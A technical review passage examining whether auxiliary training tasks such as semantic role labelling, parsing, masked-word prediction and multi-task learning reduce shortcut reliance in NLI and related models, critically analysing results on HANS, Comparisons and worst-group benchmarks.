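Joint training on the relation questions raised accuracy by 3 points on the challenge set and from 72.0% to 73.8% on the hard items. Joint training on general questions (VQA) had no such effect. This fits the idea that an auxiliary task helps when it requires the distinction that the shortcut ignores. But when ViLBERT trained on the tasks one after the other, VQA helped and the relation questions made no difference. Akula and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs, so gains of 2 or 3 points may be partly due to chance.

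They also tried a method that needs no second task, training the model to prefer the right match between a description and an object over mismatched ones from the same batch. The better of two versions scored 73.4% on the challenge set, almost as high as joint training with the relation questions, but accuracy on the full test set fell by about a point. The second task was therefore useful mainly because it improved the challenge score without lowering accuracy on the full test set. The best model was still far behind people, who scored 96% on a sample of 100 descriptions from the challenge set.

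## Does training on sentence-structure tasks help?

Joint training on semantic role labelling, which means identifying who did what to whom, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62% to 66%. The researchers chose their settings using data made from the HANS templates, so the result is weak evidence of what someone without such data would gain. The improvement was also slightly smaller than the one Tu and colleagues got from related sentence-pair tasks. Training on parsing before NLI helped BERT by about 3 points but did not help RoBERTa.

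### Who did what to whom

For each verb in a sentence, semantic role labelling marks who performed the action, who or what it affected, and often when and where it happened. Cengiz and Yuret (2020), in *Joint Training with Semantic Role Labeling for Better Generalization*, illustrate it with the judge and the banker:

| Sentence | Who did the stopping | Who got stopped |
|---|---|---|
| "The judge by the actor stopped the banker." | the judge by the actor | the banker |
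| "The banker stopped the actor." | the banker | the actor |

The two sentences use the same words in different roles, so information about roles can help a model answer "non-entailment". In role labelling, unlike paraphrase identification, the model reads one sentence at a time, so it cannot lower the loss by comparing the words of two sentences. However, the NLI head may not use what the encoder learns about roles.

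Pre-training may leave room for training on sentence structure to help. In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, Wu, Peng and Smith (2020) tested how well a linear layer could predict sentence structure from a frozen RoBERTa-base. They compared it with a parser that could adjust the whole network. On grammatical structure, the linear layer scored 81.7 and the parser 95.2. On semantic dependencies, which link words to their arguments much as role labels do, they scored 70.7 and 94.2. The larger gap for semantic dependencies suggests that grammar is easier to extract from RoBERTa than roles are.

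Cengiz and Yuret attached two heads to BERT-base, one for MNLI and one that gives every word a role tag. The role-labelling data had about 280,000 examples, one for each verb, from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated English texts. They sampled tasks in proportion to the size of their datasets, so roughly 58% of the batches were MNLI.

### Results on HANS

Joint training improved accuracy on all three parts of HANS when entailment was the wrong answer, and lowered it slightly when entailment was right:

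| Part of HANS | Correct answer | MNLI only | MNLI and role labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 96% | 91% |
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 51% | 71% |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 100% | 98% |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 5% | 13% |
| Constituent | Entailment | 99% | 95% |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 18% | 25% |

A general shift towards answering "non-entailment" explains little of the gain on lexical overlap. Randomly changing 5% of the first model's "entailment" answers to "non-entailment" would have lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs by the same 5 points, but would have raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs only from 51% to about 54%.

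The gains varied a great deal between constructions. These are some of the scores on pairs where entailment is wrong:

| Construction | MNLI only | MNLI and role labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 68% | 83% |
| Passive turned into active | 1% | 51% |
| Relative clause on the subject | 10% | 24% |
| Clause from an "if" or "unless" sentence, first type | 46% | 71% |
| Clause from an "if" or "unless" sentence, second type | 0% | 0% |
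| Clauses joined by "or" | 7% | 2% |
| Adverbs of uncertainty | 8% | 6% |

Passives account for almost half of the improvement on lexical overlap. For example, the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", though the words are in nearly the same order. The model could have improved on such pairs by rejecting passives in general, including the passives in HANS that do entail their hypotheses. Cengiz and Yuret don't report results for the entailed passives separately, but these make up a fifth of the entailed lexical overlap pairs. If they caused the whole 5-point loss on those pairs, accuracy on the entailed passives fell by about 25 points, half as much as it rose on the non-entailed ones.

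A method that uses grammar without roles did much worse on passives. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Enhancing Generalization in Natural Language Inference by Syntax*, ran a parser on both sentences and passed the resulting trees through an extra network on top of BERT. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 81.8% on swapped subjects and objects, but only from 0.5% to 11.1% on passives. Their trees record which words are linked but not the type of link, and an active sentence and its passive counterpart have nearly the same links, whereas role labels distinguish them. The studies being compared have different designs, but the comparison is some of the best evidence that role labelling contributed information about roles and not just more training.

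Role labels should help less when the roles are the same in both sentences. "Hopefully the presidents introduced the doctors" doesn't entail "The presidents introduced the doctors", yet the presidents are the introducers in both. The lack of progress on adverbs and on "or" fits this expectation. The 25-point gain on one type of "if" sentence is harder to explain, unless the model learned from how role labelling marks whole clauses as modifiers of a verb.

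### Settings chosen on HANS-like data

Cengiz and Yuret used the 30,000 extra pairs made from the HANS templates to choose the learning rate and which version of each model to keep, but did not train on them. They did this for both models, which may be why the baseline got 51% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, near the top of the range that McCoy and colleagues found across 100 seeds.

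The joint model probably benefited more from selection, because it had more settings to try. Cengiz and Yuret tried both a single optimiser for the two tasks and separate optimisers with their own learning rates. Trying more options raises the best score on the selection data even if none of them is truly better.

They also report only one score per model. These scores vary so much across seeds that two runs of the same method would differ by at least 20 points on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs about a quarter of the time. The joint model's 71% is still well above the highest of the 100 runs, but nobody selected those runs for their performance on HANS-like data.

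The selection matters most for the practical claim. Cengiz and Yuret recommend joint training because, unlike added counterexamples, it does not target a particular weakness, but they needed thousands of labelled examples of the weakness to find their best model. Ordinary validation data would have helped little, since the joint model's accuracy there was within about half a point of the baseline's. Anyone who has HANS-like pairs could add them to the training set instead, which brought BERT close to 100% in the original HANS study. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can produce a model that does better on HANS, but not that it reliably does so when the shortcut is unknown.

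### The Comparisons test set

Cengiz and Yuret also used a test set called Comparisons, from Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", and the hypotheses come in three types, with 14,670 pairs each. If the premise were "The nurse is more patient than the pilot", they would be:

| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis |
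|---|---|---|
| Same | The nurse is more patient than the pilot. | The pilot is more patient than the nurse. |
| More/less | The pilot is less patient than the nurse. | The nurse is less patient than the pilot. |
| Not | The pilot is not more patient than the nurse. | The nurse is not more patient than the pilot. |

Within each type, the entailed and contradicted hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can get only half of them right.

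The types also test different shortcuts. A model that relies on word overlap would label every "same" pair an entailment. In the other two types, a model that relies on antonyms or "not" would label every pair a contradiction. Dasgupta and colleagues found support for all three rules in SNLI. Only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap are contradictions, compared with 61.2% of pairs containing antonyms and 58.4% of pairs containing a negation. InferSent, a pre-BERT sentence encoder, scored 84.8% on SNLI but only 45% to 50% on the three types. When the researchers added 40,000 comparison pairs to SNLI and retrained InferSent, it scored over 99% on new comparisons and did no worse on SNLI.

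Role labelling helped BERT on this test only when the NLI training data was MNLI:

| Training data | Same | More/less | Not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3% | 47.9% | 44.5% | 59.2% |
| SNLI and role labelling | 80.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 59.9% |
| MNLI | 74.1% | 88.3% | 74.3% | 78.9% |
| MNLI and role labelling | 63.3% | 97.3% | 91.9% | 84.2% |

Replacing SNLI with MNLI improved the average by about 20 points, far more than the auxiliary task did. Role labelling lowered accuracy on the "same" pairs, which test word overlap most directly. In half of those pairs the two sentences are identical, and both MNLI models presumably get these right. If so, role labelling lowered accuracy on the other half, where the nouns are swapped, from about 48% to 27%. On HANS, however, accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose by 15 points.

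Cengiz and Yuret call the drop surprising and leave it unexplained. The drop suggests that the joint model did not learn a general way to track who plays which role. Its gains on the other two types could instead come from a weaker association between "not" or "less" and contradiction. Again, each model has only one score, and the researchers chose their settings using validation data from Comparisons.

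### Joint or sequential training

Training on role labelling first and MNLI afterwards did not help on HANS. Cengiz and Yuret trained BERT on role labelling until its validation score peaked, replaced the head, and fine-tuned on MNLI. The model's HANS score was within the range of ordinary BERT models, though they give no exact figure. They suspect that BERT forgot most of what it had learned about roles while training on MNLI, but they did not test how much it had retained. The jointly trained model still labelled roles well, with an F1 of 86.0.

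A larger study of sequential training, with parsing as the first task, also found little benefit. In dependency parsing, a model finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation, for example that "doctor" is the subject of "paid". In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa to parse English before fine-tuning them on MNLI or PAWS. They also tried freezing the original weights during the parsing stage and storing the parsing knowledge in adapters.

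| Model | Parsing stage | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 84.1% | 53.3% | 92.4% |
| BERT | All weights | 84.4% | 56.7% | 91.9% |
| BERT | Adapters | 84.1% | 53.3% | 92.4% |
| RoBERTa | None | 88.4% | 67.4% | 94.7% |
| RoBERTa | All weights | 87.7% | 64.5% | 94.9% |
| RoBERTa | Adapters | 87.9% | 66.3% | 94.7% |

The models learned to parse about as well as the best parsers of the time. BERT's 3.4-point gain on HANS is the largest improvement in the table, but it is small compared with the usual differences between random seeds. The PAWS results don't measure shortcut learning, because the models were trained on PAWS itself.

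Glavaš and Vulić also compared the models' internal representations before and after each kind of training. Parsing changed BERT's upper layers about as much as NLI training did, but in a different way. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that the structure a parser needs may not be the structure that helps with understanding. Another possibility is that BERT forgot what it had learned from parsing. The adapters protected what it had learned in pre-training, but in the final stage all the weights could change, including the adapters.

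Some of the gains from parsing may come from exposure to the text rather than from the grammatical labels. When a multilingual BERT was first trained to parse Chinese, its accuracy on Chinese paraphrases rose from 76.4% to 78.7%. Training it instead to predict hidden words in the same sentences, without grammatical labels, raised accuracy to 78.6%. Cengiz and Yuret did not run a similar control, so exposure to the OntoNotes sentences could have contributed to their result.

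Joint training on sentence structure does not always help either. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base to parse semantic dependencies alongside each GLUE task, as a baseline for their own method. The average score fell from 86.4 to 85.5, almost entirely because accuracy on the small RTE dataset dropped from 79.0% to 71.1%. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 87.7%. They did not test this model on HANS.

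Work on other kinds of language model found that the benefit depends on the amount of data and on how the task is included in training. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) trained recurrent networks, an older type of model, to also tag words with detailed grammatical categories. This helped them match verbs to their subjects, especially when they had few examples of agreement to learn from. Ordinary part-of-speech tags helped nearly as much. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), training the model to generate the parse together with the sentence improved grammatical generalisation more than adding a simple auxiliary parsing task.

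### Can a side task change which rule a model learns?

Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, isolated the question in an artificial setting. They trained small recurrent networks from scratch to transform simple English sentences, in four steps:

1. They picked a target transformation, such as turning statements into questions. A structural rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. A word-order rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.
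2. They removed every target example on which the two rules disagree. Both rules turn "The newts do amuse my zebra" into "Do the newts amuse my zebra?", so examples like this stayed in.
3. They trained the same network on a side task that did include sentences on which its own two rules disagree. In one version the answers followed the structural rule, and in another they followed the word-order rule, even where that produced bad English.
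4. They tested the network on the target sentences they had removed.

For the statement "The yaks who don't amuse her quail do applaud my vulture," the structural rule gives "Do the yaks who don't amuse her quail applaud my vulture?" The word-order rule gives "Don't the yaks who amuse her quail do applaud my vulture?"

The other two transformations turned active sentences into passives and changed the past tense to the present. For passives, the structural rule moves the object to the front, while the word-order rule moves the second noun phrase there. For tense, the verb agrees with its subject under the structural rule and with the nearest preceding noun under the word-order rule.

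Each transformation had 100,000 training examples. In half of these, the network only had to copy a sentence, and these sentences included the types missing from the target task. The network therefore saw such sentences during training, but not how the target task transforms them. Mulligan and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of tasks and counted how often the whole output matched the structural rule. The table gives the gains in percentage points from adding a side task that followed its own structural rule.

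| Target | Side task | Gain over no side task | Gain over the same side task with the word-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Passives | 31 | 35 |
| Tense | Passives | 16 | 6 |
| Questions | Tense | 14 | None |
| Passives | Questions | 10 | 17 |
| Tense | Questions | 4 | 4 |

The last column shows how much of the benefit depends on the side task's rule. Learning structural passives helped greatly with questions, while learning word-order passives was slightly worse than having no side task. For tense, about 10 of the 16 points remained even when the passives followed the wrong rule. Mulligan and colleagues think the wider range of sentences in the side task contained other clues to structure. Without this control, those 10 points would have looked like a benefit of the structural rule.

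The results also qualify Tu and colleagues' conclusion that multi-task training does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its target dataset. Here the target data had no counterexamples, yet a side task still moved the networks much closer to the structural rule. However, the networks were tiny and used an artificial vocabulary, and the side tasks were much more similar to the target task than role labelling is to NLI.

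The shift was far from complete. Averaged over all the side tasks, the networks got the crucial word or phrase right in 76% of passives, 36% of questions and 8% of tense changes. Adding 1,000 of the missing target examples, about 0.5% of the training data, raised these figures to 95%, 91% and 74%. As the number of direct examples grew, the advantage of a side task gradually disappeared.

Mulligan and colleagues offer two explanations for the incomplete shift. One is that networks may learn structure piecemeal, so learning to find the main auxiliary does little to help them find the subject. On this view, a side task helps most when it shares operations with the target. Forming a passive involves moving words, deleting words and making verbs agree, whereas forming a question involves only movement, and changing tense involves only agreement. The other explanation is that all the tasks shared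 one output network of fixed size, which may have been too small.

Passives may also have been the best side task simply because they contained more evidence. The two passive rules give different results whenever the subject includes a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, in two thirds of the sentences, while the two question rules differ only when it includes a relative clause, in one third. Mulligan and colleagues acknowledge this difference but did not control for it.

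### Giving the model structure as input

Another approach is to run a parser on the sentences and give the model the result. The model then doesn't have to infer the structure, but it still has to learn to use it, and it may compare two parses as superficially as it compares two strings of words.

The results have been mixed. Pang, Lin and Smith (2019), in *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, fed a parser's internal representations to NLI models and found that HANS scores improved when ordinary NLI accuracy did. He and colleagues tried one version of this with BERT and raised its HANS score from 57.9% to 59.5%, while their own method reached 63.5%. Wu and colleagues supplied RoBERTa-base with graphs of semantic dependencies. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 2.9 points for lexical overlap and 3.7 for subsequence, but did not improve for constituent.

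Parsed input can also lower accuracy. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) found that it raised BERT-large's accuracy by 11 to 17 points on sentences with a modifier after the subject. But accuracy fell by 26 points on sentences with adverbs like "hopefully", and by 36 points on sentences like "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", which does not entail that the tourists shouted. The parse shows how the words fit together, but not that "believed" leaves open whether the tourists shouted.

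In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches. They added the roles after each training sentence but left the test sentences unchanged. BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS rose from 62.9% to 69.8% over five seeds. The standard deviations were 7.8 and 5.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. RoBERTa's accuracy fell slightly on all three parts of HANS.

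Moosavi and colleagues got much clearer results on SWAG, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description. They replaced one wrong ending with the premise's words in a different order, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". With the added roles, BERT's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.1% and RoBERTa's from 49.1% to 60.9%, while both lost about 2 points on ordinary SWAG questions. But BERT gained almost as much on wrong endings made by replacing a verb with its opposite, which left the roles unchanged, so knowledge of roles cannot fully explain the improvement.

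In 2025, Min and colleagues tested a richer kind of structure, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of concepts linked by their roles and leaves out much of the grammar. They gave BERT these graphs during both training and testing, either as text or through a separate graph network. They also added the graphs to prompts for GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it.

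| Model | Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentences | 84% | 52% |
| BERT | Sentences and AMR as text | 83% | 47% |
| BERT | Sentences and AMR as a graph | 84% | 49% |
| BERT | AMR only | 74% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Sentences | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Sentences and AMR | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | AMR only | 68% | 70% |

BERT scored similarly on HANS with and without AMR, but it gave mostly opposite answers. With sentences alone, it nearly always answered "entailment". With AMR added as text, it answered "non-entailment" for about 87% of the pairs, and rejected even the inference from "Clearly the bankers waited" to "The bankers waited". These results are averages over ten runs, so one unlucky seed doesn't explain the change.

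GPT-4o also said "no" more often when it had the AMR graphs, about 1,800 more times on HANS and 2,300 more on MNLI. Judging by the changes in accuracy, most of the extra answers were right on HANS and wrong on MNLI. Min and colleagues attribute this to AMR magnifying small differences between sentences. A difference between the graphs is often a good reason to reject entailment in HANS, but sentences in MNLI often express the same idea in different words. For example, one premise says that "everything you're looking for is available" at a shopping mall, and the hypothesis says that everything can be found there, yet their graphs scored only 27.7 out of 100 for similarity. Rejecting entailment whenever the graphs look different is itself a shortcut that happens to work on HANS.

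## When does a second task help, and when does it add shortcuts?

A second task helps when it rewards the encoder for representing the core feature of the target task. It adds shortcuts when it rewards the encoder for representing another feature that happens to correlate with the target label in the training data. Two studies, each examining one of these cases, find large effects in artificial data with known features, but their results on real data are much less clear.

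### Reconstruction as the second task

In the two-feature model of ordinary training, the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature (variance 0.1 versus 0.6), so a classifier gives it too much weight. Kulkarni and colleagues looked for an auxiliary task that would favor the core feature instead, and chose reconstruction, in which the model gets the features with random noise added and has to recover the original values.

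Suppose the model reconstructs each feature separately, by multiplying its noisy value by a weight w. If x is the original value and e is the added noise, the expected squared error is

E[(x − w(x + e))²]

This is lowest when w = E[x²] / (E[x²] + noise variance). Each feature is centred on +1 or −1, so E[x²] is v + 1, where v is the feature's variance. The best weight is therefore

w = (v + 1) / (v + 1 + noise variance)

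With a noise variance of 1, this gives 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62, for the core feature and 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, for the spurious one. The added noise is the same for both, so the feature with more variance keeps more of its signal. The core feature's higher variance therefore makes it more worthwhile to reconstruct, although it also makes the feature harder to use for classification.

The preference is mild, however, because reconstruction still gives the spurious feature substantial weight, and no amount of noise can make the core weight more than 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45, times as large. The second task gives the core feature priority if the model can't represent both, but it doesn't otherwise discourage the model from representing the spurious feature.

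### Why the shared layer has to be small

A simplified version of the problem shows when this priority matters. The first small amount of weight on the core feature reduces the squared error at a rate of 3.2 per unit, compared with 2.2 for the spurious feature. The core feature's rate declines as its weight increases, reaching 2.2 at a weight of 0.19. So if the two weights can add up to no more than 0.19, it is best to put all of the weight on the core feature. If they can add up to 1.14 or more, both features get their ideal weights and there is no competition.

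Kulkarni and colleagues simulated two tasks that shared a layer with one weight for each of two features. Each task had its own head. They fixed the sum of the shared weights' absolute values at either 0.1 or 10, and made the reconstruction loss count ten times as much as the classification loss. They also limited the size of the reconstruction head's weights, because large weights there could have made up for small shared ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

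| Training | Shared weights sum to 0.1 | Shared weights sum to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

With the tight limit, the shared layer carried mostly the core feature, so the classifier had little else to use. With the loose limit, reconstruction only required the layer to carry both features. The classifier could then use the spurious feature, and its score of zero means it used almost nothing else. The lack of competition explains why reconstruction didn't help in that case, but not why adding it made the classifier so much worse than training on classification alone.

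The 94.0% is also too high, because with a variance of 0.6 no linear rule can exceed 90.2% accuracy in its worst group. The simulation probably used 0.6 as the standard deviation, which would allow 95.2%. This would not change the argument, since the core feature would still vary more than the spurious one.

### Does the argument apply to masked words?

The argument assumes that the core feature varies more than the spurious one, which is often false for images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small photos into components ranked by how much pixel variation each explained. A classifier scored 45% using only the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, and 55% using only the bottom ones, which explained 20%. Backgrounds vary a lot and are easy to reconstruct, but they are often little help in identifying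 the object. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) likewise recommends reconstruction when the irrelevant parts of the data vary little.

BERT's usual training task also differs from the one in the simulation. It has to predict hidden words from visible ones, whereas the simulated model saw a noisy version of every value it had to predict. The difference matters because the added-noise task rewards a feature for its own variance. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show that for a simple linear model, masking removes this reward. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and r is the direction that the model represents, the two rewards are

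without masking: rᵀΣr
with masking: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

where ρ is the share of inputs that the mask hides. The second formula leaves out the diagonal of Σ, which contains the variances. A feature is useful for masked prediction only if it helps to predict other features.

In the two-feature model, masked prediction can reverse the preference between the core and spurious features. Their average product is 0.8, because the label and the spurious attribute agree in 90% of examples. The best weight is 0.8/1.1, or 0.73, for predicting a hidden core feature from the spurious one, and 0.8/1.6, or 0.50, for predicting a hidden spurious feature from the core one. The spurious feature is the better predictor because it is less noisy, so masked prediction would favour it.

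Text is more complicated, since the evidence for a label is usually spread over many words that help to predict one another. Masked prediction could therefore still reward the core feature. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that masking can recover a signal shared by many noisy inputs where plain reconstruction fails. But masking would then help because the core feature is widely shared, not because it has a high variance, so the formula for w is a weak basis for expecting masked-word prediction to reduce shortcuts in BERT. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) gives another reason for caution, at least for images, reporting that models pre-trained without labels had gaps between worst-group and average accuracy on every dataset tested.

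### Results with BERT

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a target dataset and, at the same time, on predicting masked words in the same texts. No outside data was involved. The loss was

L = L_target + a·L_mask + b(‖h_target‖₁ + ‖h_mask‖₁)

where h is the vector that goes into each head and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. This L1 penalty takes the place of the limit on the shared layer in the simulation. They tried values of about 0.37, 1 and 2.7 for both a and b.

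The shortcuts were negation words in MNLI, which give six groups, and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an image model on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos whose background usually matches the type of bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy. All the methods used group labels to choose the best version of the model on validation data, but only group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, also used them in training. BR-DRO is related to group DRO but identifies the difficult examples without using group labels in training.

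| Method | MNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 85.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.5% | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| BR-DRO | 68.5% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Masked prediction and L1 penalty | 69.7% | 68.2% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% | 93.9% |

On MNLI, the second task and the penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and group DRO. The 2.1-point gain is not much larger than the standard deviations between runs (1.2 and 1.5 points). The method closed most of the gap on CivilComments, but so did Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on the examples a first model got wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues took the text results for ordinary fine-tuning, Just Train Twice and group DRO from an earlier study. That study had tuned the three methods thoroughly, so the comparison is fair to them, but some of the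 differences could come from the two studies using different training code.

The experiments did not include HANS or any other test of word overlap, so they provide little evidence about the shortcut central to Tu and colleagues' work. Masked-word prediction may affect reliance on word overlap differently from reliance on negation words, because overlap is a relation between two sentences, while a negation word appears within one.

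Kulkarni and colleagues used a 5% sample of CivilComments, with 13,770 training examples, to separate the effects of the second task and the penalty. The first column of results shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the model version by average validation accuracy, and the second shows it when they chose by worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Chosen without group labels | Chosen with group labels |
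|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| L1 penalty only | 51.6% | 66.3% |
| Masked prediction only | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Masked prediction and L1 penalty | 53.7% | 69.4% |
| Next-word prediction and L1 penalty | 50.9% | 67.3% |

They conclude that both parts are necessary, because only the combination improved on ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison, including those on Waterbirds. For text, the case for the penalty is weak. Adding it to masked prediction lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points without group labels and raised it by 0.9 points with them. The first column's standard deviations range from 4 to 7 points, so even the 6.7-point gain from masked prediction alone could be due to chance. Using group labels to choose the version improved ordinary fine-tuning by about 16 points, far more than any change to the training did.

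The effect of the penalty's strength doesn't match the theory closely either. If the shared layer has to be small, a stronger penalty should help, at least up to a point. Stronger penalties tended to go with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but with lower accuracy on the CivilComments sample. The L1 penalty may not limit BERT in the way the theory requires. It shrinks the numbers in the vector, but a head can compensate with larger weights, and no single number in the vector stands for a core or spurious feature.

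The choice of auxiliary task also mattered. Next-word prediction gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this task does not suit BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a given word, and recommend the task the model was pre-trained on.

The method also depends on pre-training. In tests that started from random weights and used group labels to choose the version, worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments sample was 54.0% with ordinary training, 56.2% with the second task and penalty, and 58.7% with Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds the figures were 10.1%, 12.0% and 49.9%. A model cannot learn to predict masked words from 13,770 comments alone, and a task it can't do has little effect on what the encoder represents.

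### How a second task can add a shortcut

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, argue that multi-task training creates a risk that single-task training does not. A shared encoder has to represent whatever any of its tasks needs. If one task is recognising cows and another is recognising scenes, the encoder must represent the background as well as the animal. When most cows in the training photos stand in pastures, the cow classifier can use the background features learned for the scene task as a shortcut.

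In their formal version, two tasks have labels Y_a and Y_b, each +1 or −1, and each label has its own feature, F_a or F_b. The labels agree with probability m, which can differ between training and test data. Their Proposition 1 has two parts:

- If m is not 0.5, the best possible classifier for each task gives some weight to the other task's feature.
- If m is 0.5 but the training data are limited, a trained classifier will still give that feature some weight, because it fits some of the noise by chance.

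Suppose one task is to decide whether a film review is positive and the other is whether the film is a comedy or a horror film. In the training data, 90% of the positive reviews are of comedies and 90% of the negative ones are of horror films. Let each feature follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around its own label, with +1 for "positive" and "comedy". The log-odds that a review is positive are then

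2F_a + log[ (0.9e^(F_b) + 0.1e^(−F_b)) / (0.1e^(F_b) + 0.9e^(−F_b)) ]

The first term is the evidence from the reviewer's opinion, and the second is the evidence from the genre. For example, a slightly negative review of what looks like a comedy might have F_a = −0.3 and F_b = 1. The opinion alone gives a 35% chance that the review is positive. The genre adds 1.42 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 69% and changes the prediction from negative to positive.

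This is the right thing to do as long as the two labels keep agreeing 90% of the time. The next table compares a classifier that uses only the opinion with the best classifier for the training data.

| Share of test reviews where the labels agree | Opinion only | Opinion and genre |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 84% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 78% |
| 10% | 84% | 68% |

If m is 0.5 in training, the second term of the formula is zero for every review, and the best classifier ignores the genre.

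A single-task model could also learn the shortcut described in the proposition. If positive reviews are mostly of comedies, genre predicts the label whether or not the model is trained to recognise genre. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each task's own dataset has no spurious correlations, so a single-task model can ignore the other task's feature. But correlated labels on the same inputs would normally create such a correlation. The more plausible danger is that the second task makes a shortcut easier to extract. Earlier experiments on feature strength suggest that ease of extraction can strongly affect which feature a model uses.

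### How large is the effect?

Hu and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets in which they knew which features belonged to which task. One consisted of random numbers like those in the example. In the other, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and one task was to read the left digit and the other the right. No pair of digits appeared in both the training and test images.

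To measure reliance on the wrong feature, they calculated how much the model's output changed with a small change in each feature:

spurious score = (sensitivity to the other task's features) / (sensitivity to all features)

| Dataset | Measure | One task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Training accuracy | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| | Validation accuracy | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 |
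| Two digits | Training accuracy | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| | Validation accuracy | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| | Spurious score | 0.261 | 0.328 |

Adding the second task nearly doubled the spurious score on the random numbers and lowered validation accuracy on both datasets. The single-task models also used the irrelevant features to some extent, as expected if each task's data already contains the correlation. On the digits, most of this reliance was present before the second task was added.

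Training accuracy was no lower with two tasks, so difficulty learning the tasks together does not explain why the models did worse. Many multi-task training methods try to reduce conflicts between tasks, where a change to the encoder that helps one task hurts another. But *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also found that the amount of conflict had almost no correlation with how well the tasks generalised. In *CORE-MTL*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove that if an encoder mixes useful and irrelevant features, reweighting the tasks cannot guarantee good performance when the irrelevant features change. However, they prove only that performance will be poor for some task and some change in the data, and their experiments are all on images.

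Hu and colleagues' own results are more mixed. PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each task's update, improved accuracy on the digits by 4.5% over ordinary multi-task training, compared with 3.3% for single-task training. So a method can offset much of the effect of spurious features without taking them into account.

The problem became worse with more tasks. As the number rose from two to eight, the validation accuracy of multi-task models fell from 84.6% to 71.9% and their spurious score rose from 0.328 to 0.594. The accuracy of single-task models also fell, from 87.4% to 79.7%, but the gap grew from about 3 points to 8. Hu and colleagues describe this as an experiment on random numbers, but the figures for two tasks are the same as those for the digits, so it is unclear which dataset they used.

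On more realistic data, ordinary multi-task training usually did better than single-task training. Hu and colleagues used three collections of indoor or street scenes, with tasks such as estimating depth and labelling objects. They tested the models on buildings, rooms or cities that were not in the training data. Single-task models did 2.4% to 12.2% worse than multi-task ones. The tasks presumably had a lot in common, and the benefit of learning them together outweighed the harm from any added shortcuts. The study found clear harm from multi-task training only on datasets designed to produce it.

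None of Hu and colleagues' experiments used language tasks. The closest one predicted people's film ratings, with each genre as a separate task and the words in the title among the inputs. Part of the shared model that contributed to predicted ratings of children's films responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suspect the word "club" caused this, because it occurs in some children's titles but is associated with those words in crime and war films. On average, single-task and multi-task models performed almost equally well on this dataset.

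### Keeping the tasks' features apart

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues divide the encoder into modules and learn which modules each task should use. They add penalties that discourage correlation between the modules' outputs and encourage each task to use only a few modules. Another penalty, adapted from invariant risk minimisation, discourages a task from using modules that help in one set of data but not in another. Across the five datasets, the method improved performance by an average of 5.5% relative to ordinary multi-task training, compared with 3.5% for PCGrad. The method needs a second set of data in which the spurious correlation differs, and they used the validation set.

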